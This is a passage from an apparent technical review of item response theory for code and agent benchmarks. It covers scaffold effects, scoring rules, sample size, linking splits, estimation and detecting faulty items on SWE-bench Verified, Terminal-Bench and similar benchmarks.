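The 38 per cent attributed to the scaffold is unreliable. When a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the results show only the sum of their effects, and how that sum is divided depends largely on the assumed normal distributions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on a connected core, found by repeatedly removing runs whose model appears with only one scaffold, or whose scaffold appears with only one model, until no such runs remained.

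The core has just 10 models and 10 scaffolds, and its 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 54 to 93 per cent for the model's share and 2 to 39 per cent for the scaffold's. The shares also depend on which models are in the pool. From the full set to the core, the estimated scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance rose from 1.66 to 5.11. With the core's scaffold and pair variances but the full set's model variance, the model's share would be 59 per cent instead of 81 per cent.

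Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 items that agents solve in a computer terminal, provides stronger evidence. Every submission to its leaderboard runs in the same evaluation program, with five attempts requested per item. Of its 55 models, 29 appear in more than one scaffold. The interval for the scaffold's share on all runs is 4 to 14 per cent. The two benchmarks also differ in their items, dates and models, so the contrast between them could have several causes.

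Ge and colleagues had reported that model and scaffold abilities add together, but Bulut found that leaving out the term for each model-scaffold pair made the fit significantly worse on both benchmarks. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 per cent, in a scaffold from the company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26 per cent in that scaffold, against 38 to 39 per cent in two others. The pair term reflects how well a model and scaffold suit each other, but also chance variation between runs and differences that the labels hide, such as scaffold versions and attempt limits.

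Adding the model's ability to the scaffold's still predicts results fairly well. For 36 SWE-bench Verified runs whose model and scaffold appeared only separately in the fitting data, the predicted solve rate was off by 7.4 percentage points on average. Predicting with the mean of the same model's other runs gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the scaffold didn't help. On Terminal-Bench, the error was 4.1 points when adding the abilities and 4.9 when using the model's mean.

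For a study of generalisation, the cleanest choice is to run every model in the same scaffold. Which scaffold is used may not matter much for the ranking. Bulut estimated model effects on Terminal-Bench using only runs outside Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference scaffold, and these estimates correlated at 0.95 with the same 25 models' abilities in Terminus 2.

However, this analysis treats each scaffold's effect as the same on every item. A scaffold that runs a project's tests automatically might help a lot with repairing code and hardly at all with summarising it. In a pool with mixed scaffolds, that difference could look like a second ability of the models. Running several models in at least two scaffolds on all the held-out tasks would reveal the scaffold's uneven effect.

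### Scoring an item

Each column represents one problem with a fixed prompt and scoring rule. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on response matrices, lists six scored versions of CRUXEval, a test of predicting a program's inputs and outputs. It also notes that the same model scores differently under the two prompt formats of BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems. If an analyst took some rows from one version and the rest from another, differences between the versions would appear as differences between the models.

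Unit tests and exact match both produce a 1 or a 0, which suits the item response models described so far. In CrossCodeBench, only five of the 112 evaluation tasks use exact match. The other 107 use BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure text overlap. BLEU normally pools a model's outputs over a whole test set, so building the matrix requires a separate BLEU score for each item. Standard BLEU then gives zero to any output that shares no four-word sequence with the reference, even if the output is nearly right.

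#### Repeated attempts

The same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. Let p be its chance of success on a single attempt, as given by the item response model. If attempts are independent, the chance of k successes in n attempts follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k | θ) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Four successes in five attempts have a probability of 0.38 if p is 0.73 and 0.16 if p is 0.50, so that result is about 2.5 times as likely at the higher ability. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) combines this formula with the one-parameter model, and Bulut does the same for Terminal-Bench. A majority vote would instead treat three successes out of five like five out of five. Majority voting barely changed Bulut's variance shares, but those summarise 143 runs, and the lost information could matter more when estimating a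 single item.

The assumption that repeated attempts at an item are independent can fail. A model may have a blind spot that makes it fail an item every time, even though its general ability suggests a 50% chance of success. In the extreme case where a model always or never solves each item, five attempts give no more information than one. The formula treats them as five independent observations, which makes the standard error of ability too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2.

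All test takers also need the same attempt limit. An agent that solves an item 27 per cent of the time has a 79 per cent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. If its scaffold can recognise and submit a successful attempt, the agent will look much more able than an identical one with a single attempt.

#### Partial scores

Some scores have a few ordered levels. A generated program might earn 0 if it does not run, 1 if it runs but fails a test, and 2 if it passes every test. The graded response model describes the chance of reaching level k or higher:

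P(Y ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − bₖ)))

Each level has its own difficulty bₖ, and all levels of the item share one discrimination, a. With a = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, a model at θ = 0 has a 50 per cent chance of reaching at least level 1 and a 27 per cent chance of reaching level 2, so it has a 23 per cent chance of reaching exactly level 1. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) apply this item response model to the ordered ratings that language models give when they grade other systems' outputs.

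For a continuous score y between 0 and 1, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, let the two-parameter curve stand for the expected score μ. They choose the abilities and item parameters that maximise the sum, over all cells, of

y log μ + (1 − y) log(1 − μ)

When y is 0 or 1, this is the usual log-likelihood, so one analysis can combine continuous and right-or-wrong scores. Combining them requires both kinds of score to have the same expected value at a given ability. The share of unit tests passed might roughly meet this requirement. BLEU on translation probably would not, because the curve approaches zero for weak models, but copying the input scores far higher than that. A floor like the guessing parameter c would partly fix this.

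#### The cost of a threshold

Analysts often avoid these models by counting every score above some threshold as a success, which discards information. If a test taker's scores vary normally around an unknown mean with a known standard deviation, a threshold at the mean keeps 64 per cent of the Fisher information about that mean. A threshold one standard deviation away keeps 44 per cent. At two standard deviations, only 13 per cent remains, so the analyst needs almost eight times as many items to match the precision of the original scores.

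A threshold can also shift the estimates. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appear on two leaderboards for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. One leaderboard recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. The right-or-wrong records tended to yield higher ability estimates. When the researchers converted the probabilities by marking a model right if its most probable option was correct, average accuracy moved much closer to the other leaderboard's.

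For translation, copying the input scores above 40 BLEU on average, so a threshold of 40 would probably count many unedited copies as successes. Running the translated program against tests avoids an arbitrary threshold, if the source dataset includes tests or someone can write them.

#### Blank cells

A model scores zero on an item it fails, but an item it never attempted is left blank. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems that grows over time, has 72 models and 1,055 items but is only 88.8 per cent full, because older models attempted earlier, smaller versions. Filling the blanks with zeros would make the older models look weaker and the newer problems look harder than they are. Stanford AIMS Lab warns that the blanks are also not random, because the newer models tend to be more capable. Item response models can leave these cells empty and estimate each test taker's ability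 from the items it attempted.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, an item without a patch counts as unsolved. This scoring is reasonable when the agent ran and produced no patch, but misleading when the evaluation program crashed.

### How many test takers an analysis needs

Human tests usually have many more people than questions, whereas benchmarks have far more items than models. Zhou and colleagues, for example, analysed 41,871 items with 12 models. More items make each ability estimate more precise but do little to improve estimates of the item parameters. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, the error in item parameters shrank roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of test takers, and the error in abilities as 1/√J, where J is the number of items. Querying the same model again reduces noise in its results but does not add a test taker.

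Item difficulties are estimated imprecisely when there are few test takers. Even if every ability were known exactly, the standard error of a Rasch item's difficulty would be at least 2/√N, where N is the number of test takers. That is 0.58 with 12 test takers, 0.50 with 16 and 0.14 with 200. The first two are large on a scale where a test taker has a 50 per cent chance of success when ability equals difficulty and a 73 per cent chance when ability is one unit higher.

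Estimating discrimination as well is harder. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical guideline of at least 200 test takers for a stable two-parameter fit. Its own two-parameter fit, with 15 models, failed to converge and placed abilities between −15.9 and +11.1. When there are few models, there are often items that all the stronger models happen to solve and all the weaker ones fail. For such an item, the fit keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the estimate of *a* grows without limit. If every model solves an item, or none does, its difficulty has no finite estimate.

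Estimates of item discrimination can be exaggerated even with a pool of 192 models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) randomly split such a pool in half and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. In the other half, the estimated discrimination of those items was only 28 per cent as high on one benchmark and 38 per cent as high on another. Adding prior distributions, which pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, raised these figures to 68 and 76 per cent.

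Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report the broadest study of the problem in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three item response models, and compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. They used simulated data because nobody knows the true parameters of a real benchmark. The methods were marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over an assumed distribution of ability; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of parameters; variational inference, a faster approximation to Markov chain Monte Carlo; and a neural network.

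The classical estimation methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could give inaccurate item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a normal distribution. Bulut reports the finding that 30 test takers are too few to estimate item parameters well. CrossCodeBench has only 16 or 32 fine-tuned test takers per set, and they come from three base models, so their abilities may form clusters rather than follow a normal distribution.

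Jiang and colleagues recommend that analysts simulate from their own fitted model to find out whether their design is large enough. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes a check of this kind. Adapted to a response matrix with gaps, the procedure is:

1. Fit the chosen model to the real matrix and save the estimated abilities and item parameters.
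2. Use them to calculate the chance of success in each cell, then draw a random result from that chance. Leave blank the cells that are blank in the real matrix.
3. Fit the model to the simulated matrix with the same method and settings.
4. Put the new estimates on the original scale by matching means and standard deviations.
5. Compare the new estimates with the saved ones, using both their correlation and the typical size of the error.
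6. Repeat with fresh random draws, and report how much the results vary.

Bulut ran a similar check on simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds. Estimated item difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. Estimated model effects correlated at 0.97 with their true values when the pair effects were small, but at only 0.82 to 0.84 when they were large.

The check can be too optimistic. If the discriminations were overestimated because the pool was small, the simulated items will be more informative than the real ones. The simulated data also follow the fitted model exactly, so good recovery is not evidence that one ability is enough. The analyst should also simulate data from two abilities and count how often the planned test detects the second.

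The number of test takers also limits that test. In the earlier example, a second shared ability showed up as a correlation of 0.80 instead of 0.64. To detect that difference four times out of five at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 71 independent test takers, even with perfectly measured scores. With 16, the chance is about 23 per cent, so the study could easily miss a second shared ability, however many items each task had.

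### Why related models are not independent cases

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, or merges of several models' weights, so using leaderboards to get more rows is less easy than it seems. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 leaderboard entries and found only 869 distinct checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and 50 combinations of base family and size.

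Models from the same family share most of their pre-training, so they are likely to share gaps in knowledge and fail the same items. For one MMLU subject, Takayama and Shimizu plotted each model's estimated ability against its average probability of a correct answer. A separate band, made up mostly of models derived from Mistral, had higher estimated abilities than other models with the same average. Weighting the items by discrimination largely merged the bands, so the Mistral family differed from the other models in which items it did well on.

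Paquin and Jain consider the redundancy harmless for estimating item parameters from 1,000 models, though they recompute every model-level statistic without the duplicates. To support the item estimates, they report a correlation of 0.992 between difficulties estimated from two random halves of the pool. But related models probably ended up in both halves, so the correlation is weak evidence that the difficulties would hold for a new family. Keeping each family within one half would be a harder test.

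A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If N test takers come in families of m, and the relevant results correlate at ρ within a family, the effective number of test takers is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 entries in 50 equal families and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 95. For the 16 conditions of a CrossCodeBench split, it is about 4 after allowing for the unequal family sizes.

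Related models can also distort the estimated number of abilities. Suppose PLBART handles Java better than its general strength predicts, and CodeT5 handles it worse. If every fine-tuned version inherits this difference, seven versions of each model would produce a strong pattern across 14 rows. The pattern would look like a separate Java ability, although only two independent cases support it.

Analysts can repeat the analysis with one model per family, or estimate uncertainty by resampling whole families instead of single models. A merged model belongs to several families, so it is safest to leave it out. These steps are not enough for a study with only three base models, which needs more base models rather than more prompts.

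### What a benchmark must publish

This analysis requires each model's result on each item, not just its average score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models across benchmarks using averages, because many benchmarks do not release results for individual items. One drawback of its method is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles that benchmark's weight, even though no answers change.

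*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish item-level results by default. The paper introduces OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record keeps the original item separate from the input the model received, and also stores the model's configuration, response and scores. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so some of the response matrices are too small for a two-parameter fit.

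A test of cross-task generalisation needs some further details, especially about training:

| What to publish | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Base model, parent models, training tasks and seed for each test taker | Grouping relatives and marking each task as seen or unseen |
| Scaffold version, prompt and attempt limit | Separating the model's contribution from its setting |
| Task, source dataset and repository for each item | Looking for links between items |
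| The output of every attempt | Counting invalid answers and applying a different scoring rule |
| The score of every attempt, with blanks where there was none | Fitting the item response model |
| The average score originally reported | Finding damaged files |

The last row matters because a run's item file can contradict its overall score. Bulut found this in two of the 41 SWE-bench Verified runs with a stated overall score. One had a stated score of 69.6 per cent, but its file marked every item unsolved. The other had a stated score of 52.8 per cent, but its file marked 89.8 per cent of items unsolved. Keeping these two runs would have raised the estimated pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. Another 127 runs had no stated score, so they could not be checked this way.

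If a benchmark publishes its items, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. The benchmark can reduce this risk by releasing scores under anonymous item codes and keeping the problems private. These scores are enough to fit an item response model, but outside researchers can't read the items to find out why two of them produce similar results, or rescore an answer that failed only because of its format.

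## Estimating difficulty and discrimination, and putting splits on one scale

Item response theory can distinguish hard tasks from weak models only if some models attempt both sets of tasks, or if the groups of models attempting different sets share some items. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the tasks are hard or that the models are weak, and more results of the same kind wouldn't help.

The Rasch model's predicted chances of success depend only on the gap θ − b between ability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty leaves them unchanged. Suppose one group of models solves 50 per cent of a set of repair items, and another group solves 50 per cent of a set of translation items. Either score could come from average models facing average items (0 − 0 = 0) or from strong models facing hard items (1 − 1 = 0).

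The scale's arbitrary zero causes no problem within one complete response matrix, because the results still determine how far apart the models are and how far apart the items are. It becomes a problem when an analyst compares two matrices, because each has its own zero.

Failure rates have a similar weakness. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* argues against using them to measure difficulty because they ignore how capable the failing models were. This matters most when different models attempt different items. If every model attempts every item equally often and the Rasch model holds, failure rate and b rank the items in the same order but space them differently.

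### Linking splits through shared models or items

Linking places separately estimated abilities and difficulties on one scale. Suppose that three models, P, Q and R, attempted both the repair items and the translation items, and that each analysis set the average ability of its own group to zero:

| Model | Ability from repair items | Ability from translation items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
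| P | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Q | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| R | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |

The three models are average for the repair group but one unit above average for the translation group, so the repair group is one unit stronger. Subtracting 1 from every ability and difficulty in the translation analysis puts both sets on the repair scale. A translation item that had b = 0 now has b = −1. The repair items are therefore harder, even though both groups scored 50 per cent.

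The two-parameter model also has an arbitrary unit, so linking it takes two numbers:

θ on scale 1 = A × (θ on scale 2) + B

A is the ratio of the standard deviations of the shared models' abilities on the two scales, and B makes their mean abilities match. The analyst transforms difficulties in the same way as abilities and divides each discrimination by A.

Shared items can also put two groups on one scale. If each group's average ability is set to zero and the same items come out one unit harder in one group, that group is one unit weaker on average. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) describes a study in which some students took exams written by AI and others took questions from standardised tests. Both groups were linked by shared pre-test questions, called anchor items. The analysis assumed that each student's ability stayed constant between the pre-test and the exam.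 The equivalent mistake with code models would be to give them the anchor items before fine-tuning and the held-out items afterwards. The anchors must also be equally hard for models of the same ability in both groups, and they won't be if one group has trained on them.

Once an analyst has reliable item parameters, any subset of the items can place a new test taker on the scale, as Chen, Li and colleagues explain in *Item Response Theory – A Statistical Framework for Educational and Psychological Measurement* (2021). Bulut tested this on SWE-bench Verified, choosing each item to match the current estimate of a run's ability. After 25 items, the ability estimates correlated at 0.98 with those from all 500 items. The predicted solve rate was off by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.0 points when the prediction was the share of 25 random items solved.

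#### Weak links and missing links

The two versions of Tk-Instruct that attempted all six of CrossCodeBench's held-out sets could link the sets, but only imprecisely. Suppose a model's performance on a given set typically departs from its general ability by 0.5. Even with perfectly measured scores, a link between two sets based on two models would have a standard error of about 0.5, enough to turn an expected score of 50 per cent into 62 per cent. With 20 independent models, the error would be about 0.16. The two versions of Tk-Instruct probably share strengths and weaknesses, which would raise their error above 0.5.

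Anchor items would be an easier fix. With 16 models in each group and 50 anchors, the standard error could be as low as about 0.1, if the Rasch model holds and the anchors are equally new to all the models tested.

When two splits share neither models nor items, the analyst can add the same constant to all the abilities and difficulties in one split without changing the fit. Estimation software may still return a single scale, because a common prior distribution for ability pulls both groups towards the same average. The standard errors look normal, but the comparison depends on assuming that the groups are equally able on average. For CrossCodeBench, this would mean assuming that fine-tuning on different tasks produced equally able models, which is part of what the benchmark is supposed to test.

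Ge and colleagues partly get around this by predicting an item's difficulty from its features, which works even for items no agent has attempted. But this can link repair with translation only if features such as input length have the same relation to difficulty in both tasks.

Overlap does not have to be complete. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) examines sparse results in which items differ so widely in difficulty that simple averages are misleading. Item response theory recovered the known order of difficulty exactly in all four domains, which range from language tests to driving safety. However, each item in the language domain is a whole dataset, and ordering datasets is much easier than estimating the differences in difficulty between thousands of single problems.

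### Estimation, step by step

The analyst first fixes the scale. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) adds a penalty that pulls the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. Takayama and Shimizu constrain the items instead, setting the average difficulty and average log discrimination to 0. The choice doesn't affect the predictions, but an ability of 1 means different things under the two conventions.

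If the analysis allows negative discriminations, the direction of the scale is also undetermined. Reversing the sign of every a, b and θ leaves the fit unchanged, so weak models can get the highest θ estimates.

The next step is to estimate the item parameters. Marginal maximum likelihood chooses the values that make the observed results most probable, averaging over the abilities that each test taker might have. For one test taker, with result xⱼ on item j and chance of success Pⱼ(θ), that probability is

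L = ∫ [ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xⱼ × (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xⱼ) ] φ(θ) dθ

where φ is the assumed distribution of ability, usually normal. The product inside the integral relies on local independence. A common algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose starting values for each item's a and b.
2. For each test taker, calculate how probable each ability on a grid is, given its results and the current item values.
3. Adjust each item's curve to fit the expected number of successes at each ability on the grid.
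4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.
5. Keep the item values fixed and estimate each test taker's ability.

As an example of step 2, suppose a model solves item A (a = 1, b = 0) and fails item B (a = 2, b = 1), and the grid contains only the abilities −1, 0 and 1, with prior probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. The chance of this pair of results is 0.26, 0.44 and 0.37 at the three abilities. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.58 and 0.24. The estimated ability is the average weighted by these probabilities, 0.07. Its standard deviation is 0.64, only slightly below the 0.71 before the test, because two items provide very little information.

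Bayesian estimation also puts prior distributions on the item parameters and produces a range of plausible values for each. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* uses it to fit a one-parameter model to 25 benchmarks, including coding and agentic ones. It fits the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo, so the analyst has to check that the sampler has explored the plausible parameter values properly. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, a standard check, compares the variation between separate runs of the sampler with the variation within each run. The fits for all 25 benchmarks passed this check and six others. Convergence is necessary, but it doesn't show that the model describes the data well.

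#### Items that everyone solves or nobody solves

When no test taker solves an item, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty. If ten models with θ = 0 all fail an item, its difficulty is probably above 1, because all ten would fail an item with b = 1.05 only 5 per cent of the time. These results are not enough to tell whether the difficulty is 3 or 10.

Analysts often drop items that every model or no model solved. In one analysis of SWE-bench Verified, Bulut left out 27 items that none of 166 runs had solved. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, 8 per cent of their total, on which every generative model gave the same answer. But dropping items can distort a comparison between tasks. If no model solves half the translation items, the average difficulty of the rest makes translation look easier than it is. A prior distribution lets analysts keep these items, but their estimated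 difficulties then depend heavily on the prior. It is safest to report how many items in each task were solved by every model and how many by none.

#### Standard errors

The minimum standard error of 2/√N for a Rasch item's difficulty applies when every test taker's ability equals that difficulty. More generally, if the abilities are known, the standard error is roughly

SE(b) = 1 / √(Σ P(1 − P))

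where the sum runs over test takers. With 50 models whose ability equals the item's difficulty, this comes to 0.28. If all 50 are two units above or below it, the error rises to 0.44. Hard items therefore need strong test takers, and adding weak ones barely helps. To check whether reported standard errors are realistic, Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 datasets for each condition and compared the errors with the actual spread of the estimates.

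Bulut reports a median standard error of 0.14 for the abilities of runs on SWE-bench Verified. This error doesn't include all the variation between runs. For 24 runs that repeated a combination of model and scaffold already in the data, the 95 per cent interval from the earlier results contained the new run's ability only 58 per cent of the time.

### Choosing between the Rasch and two-parameter models

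Bulut fitted both models to the 473 SWE-bench Verified items that some but not all of the 166 runs had solved. The number of parameters below is calculated from the published fit statistics:

| | Rasch | Two-parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 474 | 946 |
| AIC | 53,181 | 50,663 |
| BIC | 54,656 | 53,607 |

AIC and BIC both measure how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each parameter, so lower values are better. The two-parameter model's 472 extra parameters add 944 to its AIC, but its better fit lowers the AIC by 3,462. It also has the lower BIC, even though the BIC penalty here is about 5.1 per parameter instead of 2. The items therefore clearly differ in how sharply they separate the runs.

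Ability estimates from the Rasch and two-parameter models correlate at 0.995, so someone who only wants to rank the runs could use either. Bulut kept the Rasch form for the main analysis because adding separate model and scaffold effects to a two-parameter model is harder.

Agreement between the Rasch and two-parameter ability estimates is not evidence that the items measure one ability. The Rasch estimate depends on the number of items a run solves, and the two-parameter estimate depends on a weighted count. Two such totals usually agree closely, even when the items measure different things. Suppose half the items measure repair and half measure translation, and repair and translation ability correlate at only 0.5. A total that weights both halves equally would still correlate at 0.99 with one that gives translation 50 per cent more weight.

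The better fit of the two-parameter model doesn't establish whether the tasks measure one ability either. Items may differ in discrimination because some measure the same ability more sharply, or because some depend partly on another ability.

The choice between estimating discrimination and using the Rasch model, which assumes it is equal across items, matters most when tasks differ in average discrimination. If translation items have a = 2 and test-writing items have a = 0.5, each translation success counts four times as much towards θ. A task with many highly discriminating items can largely determine what θ represents. An analyst should therefore report how much each task contributes and check whether equal weighting changes the ranking of models. With few test takers, the Rasch model is often the only realistic choice.

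### What a low or negative discrimination can mean

Success on an item with low discrimination depends little on the θ estimated in that analysis. The item might be faulty, its tests might be unreliable, or it might measure a different ability. For example, if a test suite returns the wrong verdict 20 per cent of the time for correct and incorrect programs alike, the observed chance of success runs from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of from 0 to 1, and the curve is 60 per cent as steep.

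When an item has negative discrimination, weaker models do better on it than stronger ones. *TaskEval* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2024) examined such items in two code-generation benchmarks. It used all 164 items of HumanEval+, a set of short Python functions with extra tests, and 200 methods from ClassEval, in which a model completes part of a Python class. GPT-4 wrote 18 versions of each item's prompt, varying the wording and the amount of information. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, then produced five programs for each version. This gave each model 90 attempts at each item, and its score was the share that passed all the tests.

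To handle these fractional scores, the researchers used an item response model in which ability and difficulty both lie between 0 and 1. Its expected score is

1 / (1 + exp(−a(logit θ − logit δ)))

where δ is difficulty and logit x = log(x / (1 − x)). This is the two-parameter curve on a stretched scale.

Difficulty depended heavily on the prompt. All five models solved one database-query item with its original prompt, which included an example of the answer, but its difficulty was 0.75 across the new prompts, which had no examples. Every model failed a list-sorting item with its original prompt, but its difficulty was only 0.17 across the new prompts. A single-prompt benchmark therefore measures the difficulty of one wording of each task, although some of the new prompts made the work easier by describing the reference solution.

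Twelve items had negative discrimination and low estimated difficulty. Tambon and colleagues read them and found faults in the original prompts of eight. In one, models had to calculate a cosine by calling another function whose code they could not see. The hidden function already converted degrees to radians, so models that sensibly did the conversion first got the wrong answer. Code Llama made this extra conversion less often than the other models and scored better.

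The researchers found no such fault in the other four items, but stronger models could still fail them for specific reasons. One item asked for a function that keeps only the integers in a list. GPT-3.5 tended to use a Python check that also accepts True and False, while Code Llama used a stricter one. Elsewhere, GPT-3.5 added a check for timetable conflicts that nobody had requested. This might reflect a separate ability to follow instructions exactly or just a habit of one model, and it is impossible to tell which with only five models.

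TaskEval tested the same five models on HumanEval+ and ClassEval but fitted each benchmark separately, so a difficulty of 0.3 on one may not equal 0.3 on the other. The five shared models could have been used to link the two scales, though only roughly.

To find out why an item discriminates poorly, an analyst can start by running the same program through the tests several times. If the verdict changes, the tests are unreliable. Reading the prompt and rescoring the answers with corrected tests can reveal a fault. The analyst can also fit the model to each task separately. An item that discriminates well within its own task but poorly in the combined analysis may measure something specific to that task. But a grading fault across the whole task would produce the same pattern, so this check should come after the others.

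### Using these signals to find faulty items

Several studies rank items by how suspicious their results look and then check the top of the list. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual practice of ranking models by total score. If the total contains all the information about ability in the results, the Rasch model must hold. The chance of success on every item then rises with θ, so no two items should be negatively correlated across the pool. The researchers flagged the 50 items on each benchmark with the lowest average correlation with the others, and experts reviewed them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one fault was that the grader accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

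Negative correlations can also arise when several abilities are involved, as Truong and colleagues show. This happens if one ability helps a model pass an item and another hurts, or if models stronger in one ability tend to be weaker in another. A translation item flagged in a mixed benchmark may therefore be sound.

Land and Bikel designed a more specific signal for wrong answer keys. They first estimated abilities from items that broadly agreed with the overall ranking of models. Then they fitted two curves to each item, one in which the chance of success rises towards 1 as ability increases and one in which it falls towards 0. An item is suspicious if the falling curve fits better. This helps to distinguish a wrong key from a very hard item, and does so better than low discrimination alone.

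In *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026) do not assume a particular curve. For each pair of items, they fit a never-decreasing function that predicts one item from the other and calculate how much of the variation it explains, adding a minus sign if the two items move in opposite directions. An item's score is the average of these values over all its pairs. They measure success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one.

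| Study | Data | Signal | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tambon and colleagues | 2 code benchmarks, 5 models | Negative discrimination with low difficulty | 8 of 12 items had faulty prompts |
| Truong and colleagues | 9 benchmarks, 40 to 91 models | Low average correlation | Up to 84% of 50 flagged items were faulty |
| Land and Bikel | 7 benchmarks, 114 models | Falling curve fits better | 95% of the top 200 |
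| Land and Bikel | Same | Low two-parameter discrimination | 72.5% of the top 200 |
| Hardy and colleagues | 3 AI benchmarks | Signed pairwise score | AUC of 0.861 to 0.908 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Same | Two-parameter discrimination | AUC of 0.711 to 0.873 |

These rates are not directly comparable. The 84 per cent is the best result among nine benchmarks. Land and Bikel judged most items by using GPT-5.4 to combine assessments from several strong models, and they left ambiguous items out of the rates shown. The test by Hardy and colleagues may favour methods based on correlation, because some of its labels come from the study by Truong and colleagues, whose experts reviewed items that had already been flagged using correlations.

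Only TaskEval's twelve items come from dedicated code benchmarks, but the larger studies still support using low discrimination to decide which items to read first. Hardy and colleagues warn that their score doesn't identify the cause of a problem. They also warn that it may flag too many items when a test measures several abilities, and recommend applying it within topics in that case. For a benchmark like CrossCodeBench, that means looking for faulty items one task at a time. Deleting every item whose results differ from the majority pattern would remove evidence of multiple abilities and make the benchmark look more unidimensional.

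### Why high discrimination may not separate the best models

Zhou and colleagues analysed 12 models and 11 benchmarks and found that an item can have high discrimination because it separates weak models from strong ones, yet be useless for ranking the strong ones. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses one neural network to estimate each model's ability and another to estimate four parameters for each item: difficulty, discrimination, a guessing floor and an upper limit. It predicted 80.0 per cent of held-out results correctly, compared with 72.1 per cent for a maximum-likelihood fit with the same four parameters.

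The team ranked the benchmarks on six properties and added up the ranks. MBPP tied for third overall and HumanEval tied for seventh. HumanEval ranked above MBPP on average discrimination (fourth against sixth) but below it on Fisher information (ninth against fourth). Fisher information depends on how close an item's difficulty is to the models' abilities, as well as on its discrimination.

Zhou and colleagues then used each property to select 1,000 items from all the benchmarks, and compared the resulting model rankings with those from human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Among the strong models, τ was 0.24 using all the items, 0.38 using the most discriminating ones, and 0.90 using those with the most Fisher information. The strong models had almost equal scores on the items chosen for discrimination. If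 the comparison covered seven models, as the published values suggest, selecting by Fisher information raised the number of model pairs ranked in the same order as the human votes from 13 to 20 out of 21, so the result needs to be tested on more models.

Coding agents show the same problem on a bigger scale. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The top ten submissions all solved the same 285 items and all failed the same 51, so only 164 of the 500 items can separate them. The top two each solved 396.

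A two-parameter fit to all the submissions gives a total information of 278 for a median agent but 118 for one in the top ten, so the standard error of ability rises from 0.060 to 0.092. The differences in ability between agents are also smaller at the top. Items on which the top ten all agree have a higher average discrimination (2.52) than items that still separate them (1.82). The items they agree on distinguish 2023 agents from 2025 agents very well, but they don't help to rank the top ten.

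Using paired tests, Liu and colleagues could not distinguish between the agents in any of the 29 pairs with adjacent ranks in the top thirty. Removing items that all of the top twenty solved or failed widened the spread of scores from 8.8 to 18.7 percentage points, but the tests still could not tell any adjacent agents apart, because those items had not affected the comparisons. On the larger SWE-bench Test set, with 2,294 items and agents of more varied ability, the same method distinguished between the agents in 14 of 23 adjacent pairs.

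The leading agents also solve nearly the same items. For a typical pair, the better agent solved 93.5 per cent of the items that the other solved, compared with the 77.4 per cent expected if successes were random. This overlap does not establish a single ability, because the random baseline treats all items as equally hard. Easy items alone would push the overlap above that baseline, even between agents with different strengths.

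A pool of only leading agents would vary too little to show whether two held-out tasks rank them alike. A wider pool gives better item estimates, but its high discriminations may mostly reflect the gap between old and new agents. It is worth calculating the information at several ability levels before choosing which models to include.

### Why a common scale does not show a common ability

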